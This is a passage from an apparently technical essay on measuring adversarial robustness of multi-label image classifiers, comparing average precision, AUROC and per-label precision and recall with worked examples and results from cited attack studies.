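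*Threshold-free Evaluation* gives a way to estimate this variance, but people often don't estimate it. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) says that researchers tend to forget that the rates they measure are only estimates, and shows how the uncertainty from a small number of positives affects precision. According to *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012), performance curves drawn from about 10 to 100 positives are "very jagged".

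Testing the same photographs before and after an attack removes part of this noise, because the sheep that were hard to recognize before the attack are still hard after it. But a general claim about how well the model's recognition of sheep withstands attacks would still be based on only five photographs.

Averaging over labels reduces noise, which is a decent reason to use a mean. One badly ranked photograph can change the AP of a label with 5 positives by 0.2, but that changes mAP over 80 labels by only 0.0025. Averaging also divides the effect of a real failure on one label by 80.

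### False positives and the top of the list

Why should a false sheep at rank 1 matter so much more than one at rank 400? McDermott and colleagues answer this by writing AP and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) in the same form. Draw a positive image at random and let $t$ be its score. Let $FPR(t)$ be the false positive rate at that score, meaning the share of negative images that score above $t$, and let $F(t)$ be the share of all images that score above $t$, which they call the model's firing rate. With $p$ for the prevalence, their theorem states that

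$$AUROC = 1-E\big[FPR(t)\big], \qquad AUPRC = 1-(1-p)\,E\left[\frac{FPR(t)}{F(t)}\right],$$

where AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, the quantity that AP estimates, and both expectations are over the random positive image.

The proof starts from the fact that AUPRC is the expected precision at the score of a random positive. Precision at $t$ is 1 minus the share of negatives among the images that score above $t$. By Bayes' rule, that share is $(1-p)\,FPR(t)/F(t)$, where $1-p$ is the proportion of negatives, $FPR(t)$ is the probability that a negative scores above $t$, and $F(t)$ is the probability that a random image scores above $t$.

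We can check this on the earlier list of ten images, which has dogs at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. $F$ has to include the dog's own image on a list this short, though including it makes no difference in a large population.

| Rank of the dog | $FPR$ | $F$ | $0.6 \times FPR/F$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

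The $FPR$ column has a mean of 0.167, so the AUROC is 0.833. The fourth column has a mean of 0.170, so the AP is 0.830, as the AP formula gave earlier.

Average precision differs from AUROC only in the constant $1-p$ and the division by $F$. Because $F$ is small near the top of the ranking, the same false positive rate lowers average precision much more there than further down, while AUROC weights it equally throughout.

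This division is the basis of the earlier result that correcting a mistake (a negative ranked directly above a positive) raises AUPRC more near the top of the ranking than further down. McDermott and colleagues state this result without exceptions.

The claim that correcting a higher-ranked mistake raises AP more has exceptions on a finite list. Suppose the positives among eight images sit at ranks 6 and 8. Moving the upper positive from rank 6 to rank 5 raises AP by 1/60, while moving the lower one from rank 8 to rank 7 raises it by 1/56. The proof subtracts the false positive that disappears but treats the firing rate as fixed, although the number of images above the positive also falls by one. This rarely matters on a long list. The claim holds whenever precision at the lower mistake is no higher than at the upper one, which is usually true because precision mostly declines down the ranking.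 After a successful label-adding attack, however, the list may begin with a run of negatives, so precision starts at zero and rises. Attacked inputs are therefore one of the few places where the exception could plausibly occur.

### Is it right to weight the top?

In retrieval, errors near the top of the ranking clearly matter more than errors far down. Someone who searches a photo library for sheep looks at the first screen of results, so a photo wrongly identified as a sheep at rank 4,000 doesn't affect them. When fairness between groups is not at stake, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for information retrieval and for other settings where false positives are expensive, such as picking the most promising molecules from a library for costly laboratory tests.

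They recommend AUROC for most other purposes, including comparing models whose eventual use is unknown. Their clearest example is early cancer screening. A clinic that wants to miss as few cases as possible will set a low threshold, and the order of the patients above that threshold makes no difference. The mistakes that matter are the positives ranked far down the list, which have the least influence on AUPRC.

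Both situations occur in attacks on multi-label classifiers. A spammer who wants an advertisement to appear among the top results for "scenery" attacks the part of the ranking that AP weights most. Someone who wants a car to fail to detect a pedestrian is trying to cause a false negative, and if "person" has hundreds of positives, AP will hardly change when the classifier misses a handful of them.

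AUROC wouldn't solve the second problem. In the example with 5,000 photographs and 500 sheep, removing the label from five images lowers AUROC by 0.010 and AP by 0.009. Adding it to five images lowers AUROC by 0.001 and AP by 0.045. So AUROC is about as sensitive as AP to removed labels here, and it barely responds to added ones.

Most labels in a multi-label test set are imbalanced, with far fewer positives than negatives. Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure for such data. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most popular source, with 144 citations, argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve, which is different from claiming that the area under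 the precision-recall curve is the better measure.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a real case from biology to argue that people prefer precision-recall curves because they misinterpret how these differ from ROC curves. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". It argues that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two measure different things, and that people who conclude from the gap that AUROC is inflated are confusing rarity with the seriousness of errors.

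The opposite view is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which tests a classifier on credit card data where 0.17% of cases are fraud, prefers AUPRC because a large improvement on the rare class may hardly change AUROC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that AUROC does not reflect the number of errors because it is calculated from rates.

Suppose 5 of 5,000 photographs show sheep, and an attacker gets 50 photographs without sheep to rank above all five. AUROC is still 0.990, because 50 is only 1% of the negatives, but AP is 0.056. AP is a much better summary for anyone who opens the top results for "sheep", because they will see 50 wrong photographs before the first right one.

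If 2,500 of the 5,000 photographs showed sheep, and the same 50 photographs without sheep ranked above them all, AUROC would be 0.980 and AP would be 0.922. This supports the critics' complaint that AP mixes the quality of the ranking with the prevalence of the label. For the reasons given earlier, the complaint applies more strongly to mAP than to a comparison of one label's AP before and after an attack on the same images.

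Much of the dispute is about how much harm each kind of error does. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) study three benchmarks with fewer than 3% positives in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, and object that AUROC can mask important differences between classifiers when false positives and false negatives are not equally harmful. McDermott and colleagues could accept most of that, given their own advice for cases where false positives are especially harmful.

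*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC. It rejects AUROC because most detections can be false even when the false positive rate is small. It rejects AUPRC because the paper aims to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false detections under a fixed limit, whereas AUPRC measures how few detections are false at a fixed recall.

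*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking images by the likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible false positive rate at every level of recall, and hence the highest possible AUPRC. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an image is among those that carry the label than among those that don't. The result on false positive rates also implies the highest possible AUROC, so the choice between the two measures doesn't matter for an ideal model. It matters only for imperfect rankings, where one has to decide which mistakes are worse. Models under attack have very imperfect rankings, so the choice matters more for robust mAP than for clean mAP.

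### Pooling the labels

Average precision gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. The usual mAP ranks each label separately, so this weighting cannot favour one label over another. It can in micro-averaged AP, which ranks the predictions for all labels in a single list.

McDermott and colleagues have a theorem for this situation too, although they state it for two groups of people on one list. As the prevalence in one group approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable correction lies entirely within the other group approaches one. The theorem requires the model to be perfectly calibrated on the low-prevalence group, so that, for instance, 70% of that group's cases with a score of 0.7 are positive.

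At least half of the cases that a calibrated model scores above 0.5 must be positive, so in a group with a prevalence of 1%, the model can score at most 2% of cases that high. A group with few positives therefore has few cases near the top of the pooled list, where corrections raise AUPRC most. In the experiments on real data mentioned earlier, the advantage that AUPRC gave the group with more positives had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence.

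The same argument applies to micro-averaged AP on clean images if we replace "group" with "label". It is less secure on attacked images because the theorem assumes perfect calibration, which McDermott and colleagues name as one of its largest limitations. An attacker who gives "bicycle" a score of 0.99 on photographs without bicycles destroys the calibration and puts a rare label at the top of the list.

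The dominance of common labels doesn't depend on calibration, though, because most of the positives on the pooled list belong to them. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show a person, 100 a dog and 20 a bicycle, and a model that scores every label that is present above every label that is absent. All versions of mAP are then 1. Now let an attack push the scores for one label, on all the images that carry it, below every other score on the pooled list. The falls are:

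| Label lost | mAP | mAP weighted by positives | Micro-averaged AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| dog | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| bicycle | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The order in the first column is the reverse of the order in the other two. Losing "person" changes the usual mAP least and micro-averaged AP most. Losing "bicycle" completely lowers micro-averaged AP by less than 3 points, even with only three labels in the test.

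Micro-averaging also reduces the measured effect of attacks that add rare labels. If an attacker instead adds "bicycle" to five photographs that don't show one, with scores above all others, the usual mAP falls by 0.13 and micro-averaged AP by 0.04.

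## Why does an attack hurt some labels more than others?

The label damaged in each example so far was an assumption. In practice, it depends on what the attacker wants to achieve and on how closely the model links its labels. Object size and the number of training examples may also matter, but there is much less evidence for that.

### What the attack aims for

An untargeted attack usually tries to raise the model's loss, which has one term for each label. Let $z$ be the model's raw score for a label, positive if the model predicts the label, and let $y$ be 1 if the label is present and −1 if it is absent. The product $yz$ is then positive when the model is right. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$. How fast it rises as $yz$ falls depends on how right or wrong the model already is:

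| $yz$ | Model's answer | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of a saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | confidently right | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −4 | confidently wrong | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy loss is steepest for labels that are already wrong, so an attack that follows it uses much of its perturbation budget to make them more wrong. In *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, Yang, Han and Zhang (2020) tried to find the largest number of labels that one perturbation can flip. An attack that followed the loss flipped relatively few, and they attribute this to the attack pushing outputs that were already wrong further from the decision boundary.

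The last column is for a loss that levels off at both ends. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses such a loss to focus the attack budget on outputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can change the prediction.

An attack can lower mAP further by pushing the score of an already wrong label further in the wrong direction. If an image containing a dog drops from rank 200 to rank 4,000 for the dog label, that label's AP falls, even though the threshold rule already counted the dog as missed. An attack that flips few labels may therefore look stronger when measured by mAP.

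The raw score alone doesn't show how easy a label is to flip. To a first approximation, the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that flips label $j$ has size

$$\frac{|h_j(x)|}{\|\nabla h_j(x)\|},$$

where $h_j$ is the score and $\nabla h_j$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. A label with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 needs a change of 0.2, while a label with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 2 needs 0.5. The model is more confident about the first label, but the attacker can flip it more cheaply.

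Yang and colleagues built a search on this ratio. It adds a label with one of the lowest ratios to the list of targets, attacks all the listed labels together, and recomputes the ratios before choosing again. On four datasets it flipped clearly more labels than choosing labels at random, especially with small budgets. It also beat a method that measured how hard each label was to flip alone and then chose the easiest ones. That method is weak because flipping one label can change how hard the others are to flip.

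In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the labels in advance, so most of the inequality is deliberate. The choice of target still matters. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) tests a label-adding attack on PASCAL VOC 2012 separately on the absent labels that the model scored highest, on random absent labels, and on the absent labels it scored lowest. An average success rate over all targets would hide any difference between these cases.

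### Labels with aligned boundaries

*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) explains why an attack on one label often carries over to another. In a linear classifier, the score for label $j$ is $w_j \cdot x$, where $w_j$ is its weight vector. If two labels often appear together in the training data, the model tends to give them similar weight vectors, so their decision boundaries align.

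Suppose "person" and "bicycle" are both present with scores of 0.8, both weight vectors have length 1, and the attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 1. Removing either label alone takes a perturbation of size 0.8. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, removing both takes one of size $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2} = 1.13$, which exceeds the budget. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, a perturbation of size 0.84 removes both.

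Negative correlation can also help the attacker. If cats and dogs rarely share a photograph, their weight vectors may point in opposite directions. On a photograph of a dog, a perturbation that removes "dog" then tends to add "cat". How well one perturbation works against both labels depends on the angle between $y_j w_j$ and $y_k w_k$, which accounts for whether each label is present.

The bound on adversarial risk in the 2021 paper makes this precise. It uses the hinge loss, which for each label is $\max(0, 1-y_j w_j \cdot x)$. A perturbation $r$ can raise that term by at most $\max(0, -y_j w_j \cdot r)$. Summing over the labels that $r$ hurts, the total rise is at most $C_{W,z}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and

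$$C_{W,z} = \max_{b_1,\dots,b_m \in \{0,1\}} \Big\| \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j y_j w_j \Big\|_2 .$$

Each $b_j$ selects or leaves out a label. For the two labels above, $C_{W,z}$ is 1.41 if the weight vectors are perpendicular, 1.90 at a cosine of 0.8, and 2 if they are parallel. The bound on the expected risk on new data is then

$$R(h,\varepsilon) \le R^{emp}(h,\varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,CMI\;E\Big[\sup_W\,(\ell + C_{W,z}\,\varepsilon)^2\Big]},$$

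where $R^{emp}$ is the risk on the $n$ training examples under attack, $\ell$ is the loss on a clean example, and the supremum runs over the weights that training could produce. CMI, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the trained classifier depends on the particular examples it learned from.

The three factors are CMI, the transfer of an attack between labels ($C_{W,z}$), and the budget. Yang and colleagues point out that aligning the boundaries of correlated labels lowers CMI, which helps on clean data, but raises $C_{W,z}$, which helps the attacker. They prove the bound only for linear classifiers, though they say the conclusion also holds for neural networks. The bound limits the total damage but doesn't identify which labels are affected.

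Their most direct test used Creepware, which has 16 labels and 966 examples drawn from apps that people use to spy on or harass others. They trained classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on transfer between labels. Micro-F1 pools all labels, and macro-F1 gives each label equal weight.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alignment (absolute cosine) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Micro-F1, attacked | 0.34 | 0.53 |
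| Macro-F1, attacked | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Micro-F1, clean | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1, clean | 0.66 | 0.46 |

This fits the theory, but the penalty also discourages large gradients and small margins, so alignment wasn't the only thing that changed. On clean data, macro-F1 fell by 0.20 and micro-F1 by only 0.06, which suggests that performance dropped most on the less common labels.

The bound in the 2020 paper depends on different factors: the loss on clean data, the size of the perturbation, and the size and rank of the weight matrix. Lower rank gives a smaller bound, which is hard to reconcile with the later account, because a weight matrix of rank one makes all the boundaries parallel, and that is the best case for transfer. However, a penalty that favours low rank did reduce the number of labels an attack could flip, from 10.8 to 4.9 out of 20 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and from 13.5 to 4.3 out of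 16 on Creepware. The penalty, on the nuclear norm, also shrinks the weights, so these results don't show that low rank itself caused the reduction.

Transfer can also help a label. Yang and colleagues note that a perturbation may make the model wrong on some labels but more confident in its correct answers on others. Their measure of vulnerability counts such gains as zero, whereas in mAP they can offset the losses.

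### Labels with related meanings

Some labels are related by definition. For example, every bicycle is a vehicle, so if an attacker removes "vehicle" but leaves "bicycle", the contradiction could reveal the attack. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) therefore uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to work out which other labels an attacker has to change. Removing "bicycle" also requires removing "wheeled vehicle", unless the model still predicts another wheeled vehicle.

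An attack on one label can leave labels with related meanings intact while changing a less closely related one. In the paper's opening example, an attack removed "bicycle", but "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" survived at any $L_\infty$ budget below 0.2. "Person", which the attacker had not targeted, changed at budgets above 0.125. Perhaps the model had learned to associate bicycles with riders, though this is only one example.

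The larger tests compared four attacks. A plain attack considered only the target label. A protective attack added a second loss term to keep all other labels unchanged. Another attack used linear programming to look for the smallest perturbation that would change the target and keep the other labels. The paper's own method, GMLA, extended the target to the related labels and tried to leave the rest alone. These are the results for ML-GCN with one target label and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01:

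| Data | Attack | Target changed | Target changed, no contradiction | Unrelated labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | plain | 100.0% | 75.5% | 4.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | protective | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | linear programming | 56.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | GMLA | 100.0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | plain | 99.7% | 43.5% | 1.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | protective | 96.4% | 27.4% | 0.4% |
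| NUS-WIDE | linear programming | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | GMLA | 99.2% | 95.8% | 0.5% |

The plain attack avoided contradictions more often than the protective one. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute this to positive correlations between related labels, which the plain attack exploits without using the labels' meanings. This fits the account of aligned boundaries well.

The attack also flipped labels unrelated to the target. On PASCAL VOC, which had 35 labels including the added abstract ones, it flipped 4.9% of the unrelated labels, or one or two per image. On Open Images, a plain attack on one label with a budget of 0.05 flipped 0.47% of the unrelated labels, or about 45 of the 9,600.

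The protective attack uses one loss term to remove the target and another to preserve the other labels. The gradients of these terms often point in nearly opposite directions, so a change that reduces one loss tends to increase the other. On Open Images, the attack's success rate fell sharply as the number of targets grew. Mahmood and Elhamifar hypothesize that the model has learned spurious correlations between labels.

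GMLA instead removes the component of the perturbation that would change the combined loss on the other labels. Because this constrains only their combined loss, the loss on one untargeted label can still rise while the loss on another falls.

Untargeted labels also change when one fixed perturbation has to work on many photographs. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, trained such perturbations on 25 labels from NUS-WIDE. When they gave more weight to preserving the other labels, fewer of those labels flipped (4.4%, down from 6.5%), but the attack also succeeded less often on the target (93.1%, down from 99.1%).

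### The size and position of objects

Position matters almost by definition for a patch attack, as in the earlier example where a patch in one corner threatened "dog" and "bicycle" but not "people". It is much less clear whether position matters for a perturbation spread over the whole image. Mahmood and Elhamifar mention that many labels belong to small regions of an image, but they don't test whether those labels are easier to attack.

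It is unclear whether labels for small objects are easier to attack than labels for large ones. The model has fewer pixels of evidence for a small object, so the label's score may be easier to lower, but an attacker has more relevant pixels to change when the object is large.

Single-label tests suggest that an attacker may not need to change many of the object's pixels. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes an attack that altered mostly background pixels. It pushed the correct class out of the model's top ten guesses on every image, but there were only nine images. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), removing the background part of the perturbation made models considerably more robust, but the attack was a one-step method, which is a weak test.

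Neither experiment compares small objects with large ones, or compares labels within the same photograph. They only make it plausible that a label's surroundings affect its vulnerability. A proper test would plot each label's loss of AP against the area of its objects, which should be feasible on MS-COCO because it includes object outlines.

### How often a label occurred in training

A model trained on few photographs of sheep may score real sheep only just above the threshold, so an attacker could remove the label with a small change to the image. By the same reasoning, a rare label might be hard to add, because the model has learned to score it very low on most photographs. This is a reasonable guess, but the multi-label evidence for it is indirect.

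Some of the evidence comes from comparing micro-F1 with macro-F1, since rare labels have more influence on macro-F1. Yang and colleagues report these results for undefended models under the smaller of two attack budgets. Planet is a set of satellite images with 17 labels.

| Data | Micro-F1, clean to attacked | Share kept | Macro-F1, clean to attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 0.83 to 0.49 | 59% | 0.74 to 0.29 | 39% |
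| Planet | 0.82 to 0.41 | 50% | 0.36 to 0.13 | 36% |
| Creepware | 0.76 to 0.34 | 45% | 0.66 to 0.33 | 50% |

Macro-F1 lost a larger share of its value on the two image sets, as one would expect if the attack hurt rare labels more. On Creepware it lost a smaller share, and on Planet the difference disappeared with the larger budget.

Even if attacks consistently hurt rare labels more, that wouldn't prove that rare labels are easier to attack. Suppose a model finds 80% of the positives for two labels, one with 500 positives and one with 10, and has no false positives. If an attacker then makes the model wrongly assign each label to 20 photographs, precision falls to 0.95 for the common label and to 0.29 for the rare one, although the model was equally easy to fool on both.

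Single-label research finds gaps between classes after adversarial training, but single-label models assign only one class to each image, so the results may not apply to multi-label models. To isolate the effect of training frequency, someone would have to train the same model on different numbers of sheep photographs and attack it on the same test set each time.

### An early medical case

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested two attacks on CheXNet, a network trained to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The first attack, PGD, could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 in one setting and 4/255 in another. The second used another network, trained to generate perturbations that fool CheXNet.

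| Images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.5% | 0.807 |
| PGD, limit 2 | 64.1% | 0.562 |
| PGD, limit 4 | 45.5% | 0.308 |
| Generated perturbation, limit 7 | 58.0% | 0.736 |
| Generated perturbation, limit 11 | 39.5% | 0.748 |

Under the stronger PGD attack, AUROC fell well below 0.5, so the ranking was worse than random. The stronger generated perturbation gave the lowest accuracy in the table but reduced AUROC by only 0.06. It probably shifted the scores in much the same way on every X-ray, which would make many answers wrong at a fixed threshold but leave most of the ranking intact. AP also depends on the ranking, so it too could fall only slightly under such an attack.

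These figures cover all 14 diseases together, so they don't show which diagnoses failed first. For individual diseases, Xu and colleagues give one example, an X-ray with three diseases. The attacker wanted the model to report hernia and a mass, neither of which was among the image's labels:

| Disease | Present? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | yes | 95.0% | 0.02% |
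| Cardiomegaly | yes | 97.2% | 0.5% |
| Atelectasis | yes | 72.6% | 2.3% |
| Hernia | no | not given | 92.3% |
| Mass | no | not given | 97.5% |

Atelectasis had the lowest probability of the three labels before the attack and the highest after it. One image can't establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to assume that the least certain label loses the most probability.

The study also counted how often CheXNet predicted each pair of diseases together on 22,433 test images. After the PGD attack, the model predicted diseases together much more often, and the count for "infiltration" rose from 38,000 to 210,000. Both counts exceed the number of images, presumably because an X-ray is counted once for each disease predicted alongside infiltration.

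Xu and colleagues describe this as a tighter correlation between labels, but the counts clearly show only that the attack added many diagnoses. If two labels are independent and each appears on 10% of images, they appear together on 1%. If an attack adds labels at random until each appears on 60%, they appear together on 36% and are still uncorrelated.

Tables of AP for each label under attack still seem to be rare. Recent tests mostly report averages. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) measures performance with mean AP over classes and robustness with summary scores. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports precision, recall and F1 for the top three labels on attacked MS-COCO images. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) averages the share of each text's original labels that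 the attack removed. By that measure, an attack that kept the original labels and added every other label would score zero.

### One attack for all labels, or one for each

Even a table of every label's AP under attack can make a label look safer than it is if the attack targeted all labels at once. Each photograph can carry only one perturbation, which then has to work against every label.

Let $r$ stand for a complete attack on the test set, with one perturbation within the budget for each image, and let $AP_j(r)$ be the resulting AP for label $j$. A finite list of images has finitely many orderings, so each label has a lowest AP that some attack can achieve. For any attack $r$ and any label $j$,

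$$AP_j(r) \ge \min_{r'} AP_j(r').$$

Averaging over the $C$ labels keeps the inequality. It holds for every $r$, including the one that gives the lowest mAP, so

$$\min_r \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} AP_j(r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \min_r AP_j(r).$$

The left side is mAP under the worst joint attack, and the right side is the mean of each label's average precision under the attack that is worst for that label. The two sides are equal only if a single attack is the worst possible for every label.

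Suppose a model scores two photographs for the labels "person" and "bicycle". The first photograph shows both and the second shows neither. An attacker can alter only the first, and has enough budget to push either label's score below its score on the second photograph, but not both. Either label's AP can therefore fall from 1 to 0.5, but a single attack can lower only one of them, so the worst mAP is 0.75. Averaging each label's separate worst case gives 0.5. Certification against a single patch uses the same constraint when it guarantees that at least one label is still predicted correctly.

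The inequality applies to the worst possible attacks, which real attacks may not find. A weak attack on one label could leave that label with a higher AP than a strong joint attack would. Someone who wants to know how safe "person" is should therefore attack "person" alone, then use the lowest AP that this or any other attack in the test produced for it.

In Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2025 tests on Open Images, a perturbation trained for one label succeeded on 97.6% of the photographs, and one trained for ten labels together changed all ten on 96.3%. Adding up perturbations trained for single labels had a success rate of only 29.6% for two labels and zero for ten. Attacks on separate labels thus interfered with each other, although a joint attack could succeed.

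These tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. With a budget that large, targeting all the labels at once weakened the attack very little. It could weaken the attack much more with a smaller budget, as in the example of "person" and "bicycle" with perpendicular weight vectors, where a budget of 1 was enough to remove either label but not both.

That example also shows a problem with defences that reduce transfer. If the cosine between the weight vectors falls from 0.8 to 0, removing both labels takes a perturbation of size 1.13 instead of 0.84, so a joint attack with a budget of 1 now fails on one of them. Removing "person" alone still takes a perturbation of size 0.8. Robust mAP could therefore improve under a joint attack even though "person" is just as easy to remove on its own as before.

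## What do precision and recall for each label show that average precision does not?

A label's AP falls when an attack makes the model miss the label or report it falsely, so you can't tell from AP alone which error occurred. Precision and recall at a threshold help distinguish them, because a new false positive lowers precision but doesn't change recall, while a newly missed positive always lowers recall.

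### The ten images under attack

In the earlier list of ten images, the dogs are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. If the threshold is between the fourth and fifth scores, the model predicts "dog" for the top four images. Three of those four predictions are correct, and three of the four dogs are found, so precision and recall are both 3/4. The table shows what happens if an attacker changes the scores and the threshold stays the same.

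| Attack | AP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The top dog goes to the bottom | 0.642 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The bottom image, which has no dog, goes to the top | 0.567 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| Three images without dogs move up | 0.642 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All ten scores fall equally, to below the threshold | 0.830 | undefined | 0 |

Moving the top-ranked dog image to the bottom leaves the dog images at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 10. The attack in the fourth row produces the same ranks by moving only dogless images: one to just below the top dog image, another to just below the second, and a third to just under the threshold. The two attacks give the same AP because AP depends only on the order of positives and negatives. But the first attack hid a dog, while the second made the model report two dogs that weren't there.

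In the last row, the images are still in the same order, so AP doesn't change, although the model no longer finds any dogs. AP could even rise to 1 while recall stayed at 0, if the attack lowered the scores of the images without dogs enough to rank them all below the images with dogs.

Precision and recall do not measure how far a score has moved. If the top-ranked dog drops to just below the threshold instead of to the bottom of the list, precision and recall are still 2/3 and 1/2, while AP is 0.747 instead of 0.642. This difference is irrelevant to a system that acts on the final labels, but it matters to someone who reads down a ranked list, and it gives some idea of how easily a lower threshold could recover the dog.

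### Images that don't carry the label

An attack that removes the label "dog" applies only to images that show a dog. The tester has to decide what to do with the other images, and average precision depends heavily on that decision.

If the tester attacks only the four dog images and pushes their scores below those of the other six, AP falls to 0.28, the lowest value possible for this list. If the tester instead attacks all ten images and lowers every score by the same amount, AP stays at 0.830. The model misses all four dogs in both tests, so recall is 0 each time.

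An untargeted attack on all ten images would lower the "dog" score where there is a dog and raise it where there isn't, and both changes would reduce AP. A paper that reports a robust AP for "dog" should therefore also say which images the attack changed and whether it raised or lowered their scores.

Recall for a label depends only on the images that carry it, while precision also depends on the images that don't. If every test image shows a dog, precision for "dog" is 1 whenever the model predicts the label at all, and AP is always 1. If no test image shows a dog, recall and AP are undefined, and the useful figure is the share of images on which the model wrongly predicts "dog".

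### Scoring an attack by what the attacker wanted

Song and colleagues tested on both of these one-sided sets, using 100 images that all showed a person and 100 images without sheep. They reported mAP beside counts at a threshold of 0.5, and the two results conflict sharply.

"Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations" treats the attacker's desired labels as the correct answer, so a high mAP means that the attack succeeded, whereas a high robust mAP means that the model resisted the attack. The paper's ML-CW attack is designed to push each targeted score across the threshold, while Rank I and Rank II are designed to put an image's labels in the order the attacker wants.

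| Goal | Attack | Successes at threshold 0.5, out of 100 | mAP for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "person" | ML-CW | 93 | 0.995 |
| Remove "person" | Rank I | 2 | 0.980 |
| Remove "person" | Rank II | 100 | 1.000 |
| Add "sheep" | ML-CW | 92 | 0.994 |
| Add "sheep" | Rank I | 17 | 0.982 |
| Add "sheep" | Rank II | 85 | 1.000 |

Recall for "person" fell from 1 to 0.07 under ML-CW and to 0 under Rank II, but only to 0.98 under Rank I, even though Rank I had an mAP of 0.980. For "sheep", ML-CW added the label to more images but Rank II had the higher mAP, so which attack was best depends on the measure.

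Song and colleagues explain the weakness of Rank I with an example. A model scores an image's two true labels at 0.98 and 0.99, and an absent label at 0.01. The attacker wants to remove the label at 0.98. That label already ranks below the only label that should stay, so Rank I does not need to change the image to get a perfect ranking score.

This example only works if AP ranks the labels within one image. The paper doesn't define its mAP, but there is strong evidence that it uses this version. For its measures it cites *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (2016), which ranks the labels of each instance and proves that AP is 1 when every present label outscores every absent one. The reported numbers also fit. If Rank I left "person" one place above the only other true label on 4 of the 100 images, each of those images would have an AP of 1/2. If the rest had an AP of 1, the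 mean would be exactly 0.980.

The ranking loss, the share of wanted–unwanted label pairs in the wrong order, provides a second check. Each of the four images has one wrong pair out of 19, and $4/(19 \times 100)$ is 0.0021, the value in the paper. One such image under ML-CW would give an mAP of 0.995 and a ranking loss of 0.0005, which also match the paper. If the mean were over labels, there would be no AP for "person", since the attacker wanted that label on none of the images. So the paper's mAP is almost certainly a mean of per-image AP, and it is not comparable with the mAP in papers that average over labels.

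They also tested attacks meant to invert all 20 labels on 1,000 images. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a one-step attack flipped only 6% of the labels. The area under the ROC curve within each image, again measured against the attacker's target labels, was 0.04, so nearly every pair of labels was in the opposite order to the one the attacker wanted, yet the mAP was 0.78.

To see why, take an image whose only true label is "person". The attacker wants the other 19 labels on and "person" off. If the attack achieves nothing, "person" stays at the top and the wanted labels fill ranks 2 to 20, which gives

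$$AP = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19}\frac{i}{i+1} = 0.863.$$

With two true labels at the top, the same failure gives 0.767, so a score of 0.78 is close to the floor for this task. When the goal was to swap one present label for one absent label, the same kind of attack failed to flip 90% of the targeted labels and had an mAP of 0.27. It failed about as badly, but the floor was much lower because the attacker wanted far fewer labels turned on.

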